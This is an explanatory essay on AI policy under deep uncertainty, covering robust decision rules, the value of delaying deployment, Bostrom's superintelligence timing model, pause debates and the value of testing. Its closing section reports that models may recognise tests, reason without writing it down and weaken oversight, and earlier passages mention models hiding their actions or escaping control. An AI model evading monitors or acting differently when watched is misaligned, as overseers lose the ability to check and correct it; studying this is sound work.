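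Adding an option that would itself be rejected can also change the choice. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme to speed AI up, worth 220 in the good case, −300 in the bad case and nothing if AI changes little. Regret in the good case is now measured against 220, so it rises for every other option. The largest regret rises to 120 for unrestrained development, 123 for safety capacity and 220 for a halt, while the crash programme's is 300. A government using minimax regret would reject the crash programme, but the proposal would make it switch from safety capacity to unrestrained development. Expected value and maximin don't have this problem, because they score each option separately.

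Adding a better option can help more than changing the decision rule. Suppose the government builds safety capacity and halts only if tests show serious danger, and that this plan is worth 95 in the good case, −15 in the bad case and −5 if AI changes little. The largest regret falls from 40 to 15, and the expected value at even odds rises from 28.5 to 40. A government using maximin would still prefer an immediate halt, but only by 5 points. Analysts who use Robust Decision Making look for improvements like this when they revise a plan.

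### Does robustness bring the probabilities back?

The water agency's final plan succeeded in 175 of 200 futures, but it would still be a bad plan if the 25 futures in which it failed were by far the most likely. The count is a good reason to choose the plan only if each future deserves about the same weight, and giving them the same weight looks very much like assuming they are equally likely. This brings back the principle of indifference and all its problems.

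Mogensen and Thorstad take this objection seriously. They note that the operations researchers who proposed an early measure of robustness in 1972 admitted that, if all that matters is whether an outcome is acceptable, choosing by their measure is the same as assuming equal probabilities and maximising expected value.

Counting probability estimates instead of futures might avoid the problem. The government could list every estimate of the bad case's probability that its evidence allows, and choose an option that has an acceptable expected value on most of them. If only the good and bad cases are possible, for example, safety capacity has a positive expected value on any estimate below about 71%, and unrestrained development only on estimates below 50%. But "most" requires a weight for each estimate, and the statistician Leonard Savage objected that anyone who has such weights already has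 a single probability. Someone who thinks that 10% and 50% are equally likely to be the right figure should use 30%.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply that if the evidence is too thin to support an exact figure, none of the estimates on the list is the right one, and a reasonable person would hold the whole range in mind. The weights then measure how much of the range supports an option, not how likely each estimate is to be correct. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this will convince. Researchers in the field often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct one. The reply also doesn't work when analysts count futures, as RAND usually does, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

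The objection is a good reason to distrust the counts, but it applies less to the search for failures. The water agency learned that its plan would fail if three things happened together, and it could use this information without knowing how likely that was. It needed to judge the likelihood only when deciding how much to spend on preventing the failures.

### Why settle for good enough?

Even someone who wants a robust option might ask why it should be good enough in the most futures instead of the best in the most futures. Herbert Simon, who popularized satisficing, was thinking of people who look through their options one at a time and stop when they find one that will do, which saves them the effort of looking further. Mogensen and Thorstad don't think saving effort can justify settling for less when all the options are already known.

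They find a better reason in voting theory, treating each probability estimate as a voter. If every voter can support only one option, similar options split the vote. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. When the ballot offers two versions of the mix, its supporters divide evenly between them and the tax wins.

The same could happen with AI. If there are only the good and bad cases, and each probability of the bad case from 0 to 100% gets an equal vote, safety capacity wins about 66% of the votes and a halt wins about 29%. But if the government considers three versions of safety capacity that split those votes equally, each gets about 22% and the halt wins. Approval voting avoids this because voters can support every option they find good enough, and most who approve of one version will approve of the others too.

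This only works if "good enough" means a fixed level. RAND's researchers usually define it as low regret, which depends on what other options are available, so an unwanted option like the crash programme can still change the result. In 2003 they defended regret by arguing that decision-makers don't want to look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think it is much more important that irrelevant options don't affect the choice. They also think a fixed level suits catastrophes better. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, everyone's regret would be zero despite the catastrophe.

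But safety capacity looks less impressive in the table when the level is fixed. Whatever level the government sets, safety capacity never passes in more cases than every other option. At best it ties with a halt, as it does when the government can tolerate a loss of 50. The government then needs another reason to prefer safety capacity, such as the 97 it would gain in the good case. Mogensen and Thorstad allow for this, suggesting that being good enough could be a minimum requirement and that other considerations could decide between the options that meet it. They don't reach a firm verdict on robust satisficing. Approval voting may be better than letting each voter choose only one option, but a voting method that needs no standard of "good enough" may be better still.

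### How far the method has reached AI

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water planning, energy and coastal resilience as areas where RAND uses the method. AI policy researchers have mostly borrowed the general idea without the computer models.

Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are robust across scenarios from those that depend on when AGI arrives. They count technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track their progress and forums for international coordination as robust. These should be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or through some different technology. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is coming soon, while governments should wait to see how AI affects jobs only if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want governments to say openly which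 dates such policies assume, and to reconsider them as evidence comes in.

Sarma and colleagues sorted these policies by judgement, without scoring them in a set of futures. They acknowledge that many of their robust policies won't be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. For example, an evaluation institute that takes three years to build could be valuable in 2030 but useless in 2027. They conclude that governments should start immediately and give priority to whatever they can do quickly.

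A common argument for preparing early is that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments may respond chaotically. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments will have paid early for experts and testing facilities that are useful anyway.

The opposing argument is that too much preparation does harm that is easy to miss. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present problems. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct open-source developers and keep useful defensive tools off the market. Nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued as a result. If a small chance of catastrophe is enough to justify one more precaution, it can justify almost any number of them.

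This is partly a dispute about whether safety capacity lowers the payoff by only 3, as the table assumes. If it lowers the payoff by 30 whenever there is no catastrophe, and the payoff in the bad case is still −40, it beats unrestrained development only when the bad case is more than a third likely. Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for policies that help across scenarios instead of choosing a side. But on security, they think governments should assume the shorter plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be far worse than building testing capacity too early. This is a better argument for testing facilities than for licences or bans.

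AI companies face a similar problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have policies that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of ability. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what happens if prevention fails. Each policy covers the company's own models, usually one type of hazard at a time. The policies have no clear plan for a model that escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself, or for a cyberattack that disrupts safety procedures in biology laboratories, so companies and governments would have to work out a joint response during the crisis.

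Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, through which people who can't agree on how likely a danger is could still tell each other how they would respond to it. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for what they would do in each one, when, and what resources they would commit. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also put up a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised.

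The main obstacle is that a company would pay to prepare while everyone shared the benefits. Companies may also prefer vague plans, which give them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha thinks openness might improve coordination considerably even without legal commitments. The paper's case is conceptual, however, and it doesn't test the registry in a range of futures or estimate its cost. Sharing plans would probably cost little if AI turned out well, but the bonds and extra capital requirements Mengesha suggests could cost much more.

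The closest thing to a quantitative study is the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, published in August 2026. They listed 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis, such as containing a model already in use. They also listed 28 crisis scenarios covering loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They chose scenarios that were as varied as possible, rather than the most likely ones. For each scenario, they judged whether a capability would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it might do.

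They had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and then ranked these under five decision rules. Under one rule, a capability scored whenever it would help without doing serious harm, while another also required that nothing could replace it and that the scenario threatened human survival. Most of the rules gave nearly the same ranking, with mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If this held up in a larger study, governments could start on these capabilities before agreeing on how much risk to accept.

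The results were very different under a rule that counted a capability only if it would change the course of a crisis without serious side effects. Mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model ranked first, at 32%. A government that builds only the most broadly useful capabilities might therefore be able to mobilise institutions but not to contain a deployed model. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government with most of them might still fail.

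Mengesha and colleagues present these results as a demonstration of the method and put little weight on the particular ranking. The ratings are their own judgements, and they weighted every scenario equally. They recognise that the choice of scenarios then takes the place of probabilities, which is much the same problem that Mogensen and Thorstad raise. A government also needs to know what the same preparations would cost, and what else they might be good for, if AI turned out well. The pilot can't show this because every scenario in it is a crisis.

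Nobody appears to have published a full quantitative study of AI policy using Robust Decision Making, with a simulation model, competing policies and hundreds or thousands of futures that include good ones. Building the model is a large part of the difficulty. The water agency's analysts could base theirs on existing knowledge of rainfall, aquifers and demand, but Sarma and colleagues say that no model with tested parameters yet connects what AI systems can do to how society will change. Analysts could still try many rival models, since the method doesn't require them to trust any single one. But they would have to include models in which a safety policy backfires, or the policy would look robust only because the analysis left those cases out.

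## When is waiting worth more than going ahead?

A government that holds back an AI system until it knows more gives up the system's benefits in the meantime. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much people learn while waiting and whether they could have fixed any harm caused by going ahead.

Economists worked out the reasoning in the 1970s for decisions about wild land. Once a dam has flooded a valley, nobody can get the valley back, but a government that leaves it alone can still build the dam later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping this choice open is valuable whenever people expect to learn more about the costs and benefits, even if the decision-maker doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry published a similar result that year. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies. A company that could build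 a factory holds something like a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. Building the factory uses up the option, so the company should build only if it expects to earn back both the cost of the factory and the value of the option.

### A two-period example

Suppose a government can deploy an AI system now or wait a year. Deploying now brings a benefit of 1 in the first year. After that the system turns out to be either safe, which is worth another 10, or harmful, which is worth −12, and the odds are even. Everyone will know which it is by the end of the year, but nobody can undo a deployment. On average, deploying now is worth

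1 + ½ × 10 − ½ × 12 = 0

If the government waits, it loses the first year's benefit but can then deploy the system only if it is safe. That is worth

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

The option value is 5, and all of it comes from the harmful case. Waiting avoids a 50% chance of losing 12, an expected loss of 6, but gives up the first year's benefit of 1. More generally, waiting beats deploying now by *pL* − *B*, where *p* is the probability of harm, *L* is the size of the harm and *B* is the first year's benefit.

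The value of a safe system, 10, doesn't appear in this formula. If it were 1,000 instead, both choices would be worth 495 more, and waiting would still be ahead by 5. So a large benefit is no reason to hurry if it will still be available next year. But if the delay lost even 1% of that 1,000, the two choices would tie.

Small changes to the example can reverse the result.

| What changes | Deploy now | Wait |
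|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 |
| The government can withdraw a harmful system at a cost of 2 | 5 | 5 |
| It can withdraw a harmful system at a cost of 1 | 5.5 | 5 |
| The first year's benefit is 6 | 5 | 5 |
| The first year's benefit is 8 | 7 | 5 |
| People learn only by using the system | 0 | 0 |
| People learn only by using it, and withdrawal costs 2 | 5 | 0 |
| A competitor deploys the same system anyway | 0 | −1 |

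If the loss from withdrawing the system is less than 2, deploying now is better, because the government can collect the first year's benefit and still escape most of the harm. If nobody can undo the deployment, going ahead is better only when the first year's benefit is more than 6. If the government would learn nothing by waiting, it would face the same odds a year later without the first year's benefit. Deploying would then be worth −1 on average, so the government would do best never to deploy, which is worth 0. If a competitor will release the system anyway, waiting only gives up the first year's benefit of 1.

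The case for waiting also weakens when the delay causes irreversible harm. A patient who dies during the year can't benefit from a cure that arrives at the end of it. Such deaths count toward *B*, which may then be far larger than 1.

When people can learn whether a system is safe only by using it, a small trial can be worth more than either waiting or going ahead in full. Suppose the government can deploy the system to a tenth of its users and still find out whether it is safe. The trial brings 0.1 in the first year, then 10 if the system is safe and everyone gets it, or −1.2 if it is harmful. The average is 4.5.

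The same reasoning applies to laws. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, treat AI regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. A rule that legislators could never repeal calls for some of the same hesitation as an irreversible deployment. Gibson and Tang still think regulators should err on the side of caution, because the possible harm is close to existential, but should keep monitoring the results and be willing to reconsider.

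### Learning with time or from use

Economists who have modelled the adoption of AI disagree about how fast it should go, largely because they make different assumptions about learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to stop using language models even after finding that they harm students' learning.

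Nobody knows at first whether this disaster is coming, but each year without it makes it less likely. Suppose the chance starts at 50%, and a disaster that is coming has about a 10% chance of arriving each year. After ten years without one, the chance that it is still coming is about 27%, and after thirty it is about 5%. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows, slowly at first and then faster. Companies left to themselves may adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, so a government might ban it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

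Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the damage it can do rises in proportion to its productivity. Faster improvement then means greater potential damage, while a short delay matters little to a society that expects to become much richer. In the early years, however, faster improvement can justify quicker adoption because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner. The result also assumes that, in every sector, the damage after a disaster would outweigh the benefits.

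In this model, the two economists assume, mostly for simplicity, that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm only by using AI, and are more likely to discover it when they use AI more widely. This generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

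For example, suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 a year and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3 a year, and that next year counts for 90% as much as this one. Someone who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below a third. If adoption is reversible, it is worth adopting AI fully at any chance up to about 49%, because a year of use will reveal whether to continue. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is best only below about 21%, and partial adoption is best between 21% and about 37%. (Some formulas in the January 2024 draft don't follow from its payoffs. These figures come from the payoffs.)

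The two models suit different dangers. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people are likely to notice once AI is in use and can often do something about. Learning by doing is much less helpful if the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself. But learning with time alone isn't realistic either, because people learn little from a year of waiting unless somebody spends it testing.

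Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a policy close to the small trial in the example above. A regulator either allows a release at once or requires the developer to test the system on a limited group first. If it requires a test, it uses the results to decide between a general release and withdrawal. They cite the real example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model only to selected organisations in April 2026, partly to learn about the risks before a wider release. Financial regulators have run similar schemes since 2015.

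Taxing developers for expected harm doesn't work as well in this model, because a regulator can't know how dangerous developers believe their systems are. However, the model assumes that harm to society grows with the number of users. That is reasonable for fraud or political polarisation, but a system that escaped its developer's control could do enormous damage even after a trial with very few users.

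### The human cost of delay

In all three models, delay keeps people from using a better technology. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures this loss in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than people might be able to prevent most of these deaths. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play is safe.

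The simplest version of the argument allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer life on average when

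(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. Doubling the quality of life raises the threshold to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

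The 97% has attracted a lot of attention, but it depends on ruling out every choice between now and never. Launching later may be much safer. To find the best date, Bostrom supposes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and that safety work cuts it by a fixed fraction *g* each year. The best delay in years is then

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)], where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*)

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is immediately. The table gives some of the results.

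| Yearly cut in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper has 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A reader who recalculated the figures pointed out the error in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online.)

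About 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting, before they can benefit. Another year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than roughly 2.5% times the chance that a launch would succeed. If safety work removes only a hundredth of a 50% risk each year, a year's delay lowers the risk by half a percentage point, less than the roughly 1.25 points needed to justify waiting. Delays are also short when safety work progresses very fast, because it is soon finished.

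Launching could kill everyone alive today. If safety work cuts that risk by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile for them only until the risk falls to about 19%, however high it was at the start.

Bostrom tests the result against other assumptions. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years if people care 3% less about each successive year. It drops to 6.7 if life after the launch is also twice as good, and rises to 8.4 if people value extra years less the more they already have. This last adjustment, which Bostrom bases on studies of how people value their health, is mild. In the choice between now and never, it would lower the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%.

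### Hurrying and then pausing

The paper's best-known advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to reach AGI quickly and then pause before full deployment. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers will be able to study the real system, run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. He expects the easiest gains to come first.

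In one version, safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. If AGI already exists, the best pause is 1.3 years when the risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years when it is 80%. A pause of 1.3 years would cut a 50% risk to about 26%.

If AGI is five years away, the same reasoning can favour getting there sooner. With a 20% risk and safety work that makes 5% progress a year before AGI arrives, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. The fast safety progress would start earlier, and people would get the medical benefits 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

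This advice relies heavily on a burst of safety progress after AGI arrives, and Bostrom assumes the rates of progress instead of estimating them from evidence. Researchers may well learn more from a real system than from its predecessors, but a more capable system may also be better at hiding what it is doing. If safety work went no faster after AGI arrived than before, this reason to hurry would disappear, though the deaths during the wait would still count in favour of speed.

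Bostrom also considers a case where nobody knows how risky the system is but researchers can test it. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In some versions of this case, testing lengthens the average delay by a year or more. In one, it shortens the average delay by two years because good results make a long precautionary wait unnecessary. People do better on average either way, but only if decision-makers act on the results.

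Waiting would do less harm if doctors found another way to slow ageing, because most people could then wait decades for safer AI and still live to see it. If weaker AI systems made the world more dangerous in the meantime, for instance by spreading biological weapons, a shorter pause would be better.

### Whose lives count?

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He treats the deaths of eight billion people as a terrible loss but gives no weight to the generations that would never be born. He states this limit in the paper's subtitle and leaves future generations for a later analysis. In 2003 he had argued that counting them could make even a very long delay worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction.

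Giving future generations even modest weight makes the best launch date much later. In the same comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the reader who found the error in Bostrom's table asked what would happen if people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who might come after them. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date moves from 8 months away to 11 years away, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to about 6%. People would still expect to live another 1,008 years on average.

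At the other extreme, suppose the only aim is for humanity to survive, and that dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. If the risk from AI again starts at 20%, the best delay would be about 29 years, and the risk at launch would be under 1%.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future people, and doubts that it represents people alive today either. Most of the analysis concerns how long and how well they live, not what they want. Häggström thinks few people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this. Bostrom himself notes that most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or end it. Many people alive today also want their children to grow up and humanity to continue.

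Bostrom considers concern for relatives but expects it largely to cancel out. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. The wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out this way, because nobody wishes as strongly for it to end.

Häggström also argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises the paper for never mentioning consent. This objection is separate because a launch could be good for people on average and still be wrong to impose on them. Replying to a similar complaint in the online discussion, Bostrom said that a patient can use an analysis of an operation's risks and still make the final decision. That is a fair defence of doing the analysis, but it doesn't give a developer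 permission to launch superintelligence.

How long it's worth waiting also depends on age. An 85-year-old may have only a few years left in which AI could save them, while a 15-year-old could wait decades for a safer launch. Bostrom thinks the old, the ill and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so a policy that gives priority to the worst-off should move faster. But an early launch also exposes healthy children, who can't consent, to a risk of death they wouldn't otherwise face.

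A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* noted that, according to a footnote, the 97% can also mean the share of people who die. Under the simple formula, killing 97% of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years each would then be acceptable. Bostrom answered that the formula only compares life expectancies and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people at random is morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the consequences are the same. The calculations leave out that distinction, so they can't settle whether a launch is acceptable.

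Several other critics complained that the model omits options, such as longevity research that doesn't need superintelligence, or freezing people who die in the hope of reviving them later. The model also has no outcome worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Bostrom agreed that progress on longevity or freezing would justify a longer wait, but doubted that many people would choose to be frozen.

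People on both sides have treated the paper as an endorsement of speed. Mindplex's sympathetic article *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) reports praise from the campaigner for faster AI known as Beff Jezos and fierce condemnation from the philosopher Émile Torres. But the paper warns that its analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

### The case for a long halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a global ban on advanced AI. They propose a treaty with no end date, though according to Bostrom they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with help from genetically enhanced scientists.

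Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Bostrom partly about the numbers. If the risk is 99% and falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of 35.5 years, even though it counts only people alive today. With a 3% discount rate, that delay rises to 97 years. If the risk falls by only 0.1% a year, the delay without discounting is 58 years, and if the risk doesn't fall at all, the best choice is never to launch. A person who accepts Bostrom's ethics and Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the danger should therefore support a halt lasting decades.

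Others favour a pause because controlling AI isn't the only problem. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues that even if developers learn to make AI do what they intend, the world would still face dangers such as AI-enabled totalitarianism. Solving any one of these in time might be easier than arranging a pause, but a pause would give people more time to work on all of them. The essay calls political infeasibility the most compelling objection, but argues that a pause would probably still be less difficult than solving every problem in a hurry.

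This argument is strong if people can make progress on the problems before the systems exist. Lawyers and political scientists can probably design safeguards against an AI-assisted coup without a superintelligence to study. But researchers trying to find out how a future system will behave may need the system, or something close to it, so they might be unable to use much of the extra time an early halt gives them. Bostrom gives this as a reason to pause late.

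### How a pause can go wrong

The calculations so far assume that somebody can choose the launch date. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm in practice. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. Work may move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. Governments may build a powerful surveillance system to enforce the pause and then keep the system afterwards, or the pause may never end. Chips and algorithms may also go on improving while developers wait, so that AI advances in a sudden jump when the pause ends.

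Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these, and they don't apply equally to every pause. A leading developer can delay its own launch without a surveillance system, but that pause ends when competitors catch up, which can happen quickly because leads are now a matter of months. A government moratorium can last longer, but is more likely to outlast its purpose or exempt the armed forces. A worldwide ban with proper inspections could prevent secret military work, but if it became permanent, AI development could not continue anywhere. Bostrom sees more promise in limited agreements, such as one in which the United States and China suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the data centres are idle.

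A failed attempt to pause carries some of the same dangers as a pause. If nobody heeds calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, people may take later warnings less seriously. But an unsuccessful campaign might still persuade governments to spend more on safety research.

### Is a pause insurance or a one-sided bet?

A pause rarely helps in both cases, because in the good case it delays something valuable. It could help in both if the extra work also made the system more useful, or if people would have needed the time anyway to prepare for its release. Usually a pause is either insurance or a one-sided bet, and one that starts as insurance can become a one-sided bet as it goes on.

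The table below applies Bostrom's life-expectancy formula to each stretch of a pause after AGI arrives, using the rates of safety progress given above and no discounting. A launch at the start of the stretch would succeed in the good case and kill everyone in the bad case. Losses and gains are in years of life per person.

| Part of the pause | Catastrophes prevented | Loss in the good case | Gain in the bad case | Worthwhile if the bad case is likelier than |
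|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 30% | 10 | 421 | 2% |
| The next year | 25% | 34 | 342 | 9% |
| One of the five years after that | 5% | 34 | 69 | 33% |
| Any later year | 2% | 34 | 28 | 54% |

The first few months of a pause protect against the bad case while giving up little in the good one, and the next year is still worthwhile for anyone who thinks the risk is above 9%. Eventually, another year loses more in the good case than it gains in the bad one. After 1.3 years, safety work would have roughly halved the risk, and another year is worthwhile only if the remaining risk is above about 33%. So if the risk was below about 60% when AGI arrived, the pause should have ended by then.

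These thresholds rise quickly if a pause can backfire. If a year's pause handed development to less careful people, and this turned 5% of otherwise successful launches into catastrophes, the threshold in the second row would rise from 9% to 23%. A pause belongs near the bottom of the table, even in its first month, if it prevents few catastrophes because competitors carry on or nobody uses the time for safety work.

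Counting future generations lowers the thresholds much further. If the aim is for humanity to survive, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year, the second year of the table's pause is worthwhile above a risk of about 0.4%, and the later years above about 5%. A long halt is then insurance, provided that it stops development and safety work continues. For someone who counts only people alive today, a long halt is a one-sided bet unless the danger starts very high and falls fast enough to justify the wait.

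## Which kinds of information are worth gathering in either case?

A government that holds back an AI system for a year gains from the wait only if it learns something that could change its decision. The value of information is how much better people would do, on average, if they learned something before deciding than if they decided now.

The model in the earlier example is worth 10 if it is safe and −12 if it is harmful, with even odds of each. Releasing it untested is worth −1 on average, so a government that knows nothing more should hold it back and get 0. A government that knew for certain would release the model only if it was safe and get 5 on average, so no test of this model can be worth more than 5.

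Real tests make mistakes. Take one that catches 80% of harmful models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the government releases only what passes, it gets on average

½ × 90% × 10 − ½ × 20% × 12 = 3.3

so the test is worth running at any cost below 3.3. The missing 1.7 comes from safe models held back (0.5) and harmful ones let through (1.2).

The same test is worth nothing if 95% of models are safe. Releasing a model untested is then worth 8.9 on average. Safe models are so common that they make up about 70% of those that fail the test, and releasing a model that failed is still worth about 3.5. A sensible government would release a model even if it failed, so it has no reason to run the test. If it withheld the models that failed, its average would fall to 8.4.

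| Situation | Without the test | After a warning | After a pass | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, harm of 12 | Hold back | Hold back | Release | 3.3 |
| 95% safe, harm of 12 | Release | Release | Release | 0 |
| 95% safe, harm of 200 | Hold back | Hold back | Release | 6.6 |
| 95% safe, harm of 2,000 | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back | 0 |

Information is worth gathering only if it could change a decision. In the second row, the possible harm is too small for a warning to change the decision. In the last row, it is so large that the government can't release a model even if it passes this test, and needs a better test first. When 95% of models are safe, this test is useful only if the harm is between about 24 and 855.

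Whether a test is insurance depends on what people would have done without it. Compared with releasing the model untested, the test at the top of the table loses 1 if the model is safe and gains 9.6 if it is harmful. Compared with holding the model back, it gains 9 if the model is safe and loses 2.4 if it is harmful. So a developer in a hurry may see the test as a precaution, while a cautious regulator may see it as a way to get a useful product to people sooner.

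### Measuring models that keep improving

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on software tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the test contained few very long tasks, so it could barely measure a model this capable.

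How much this imprecision matters depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect AGI to take decades should reconsider once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Even 66 hours is less than two working weeks, so the estimate was precise enough to show that Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that point. But it was too imprecise to use with a rule that took effect at 24 hours.

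METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the capabilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A government that wants to know how soon AI could take over AI research needs to know about both the rapid improvement and the weaker judgement, because researchers have to choose what to work on as well as write code.

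The day after METR's update, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. At an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had recorded inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR didn't measure those lengths directly. Workplace data is probably the better guide for a government worried about jobs, but benchmarks may be more relevant to cyberattacks, because attackers can pick the tasks that models are good at.

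Evaluations also need to be replaced constantly. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, and that test questions leak into the data used to train new models. They want organisations outside the AI companies to write new questions continually and keep some of them secret. They also think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

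### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A test result is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, studies how easily people can catch a model doing something it shouldn't. In a May 2026 report, AISI found that existing oversight methods largely worked, but identified more than twenty ways they could get worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that by December many of the properties that oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

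One common method is to read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives AISI's figures on how much a model can do without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the hardest problems any earlier model had solved would take six minutes.

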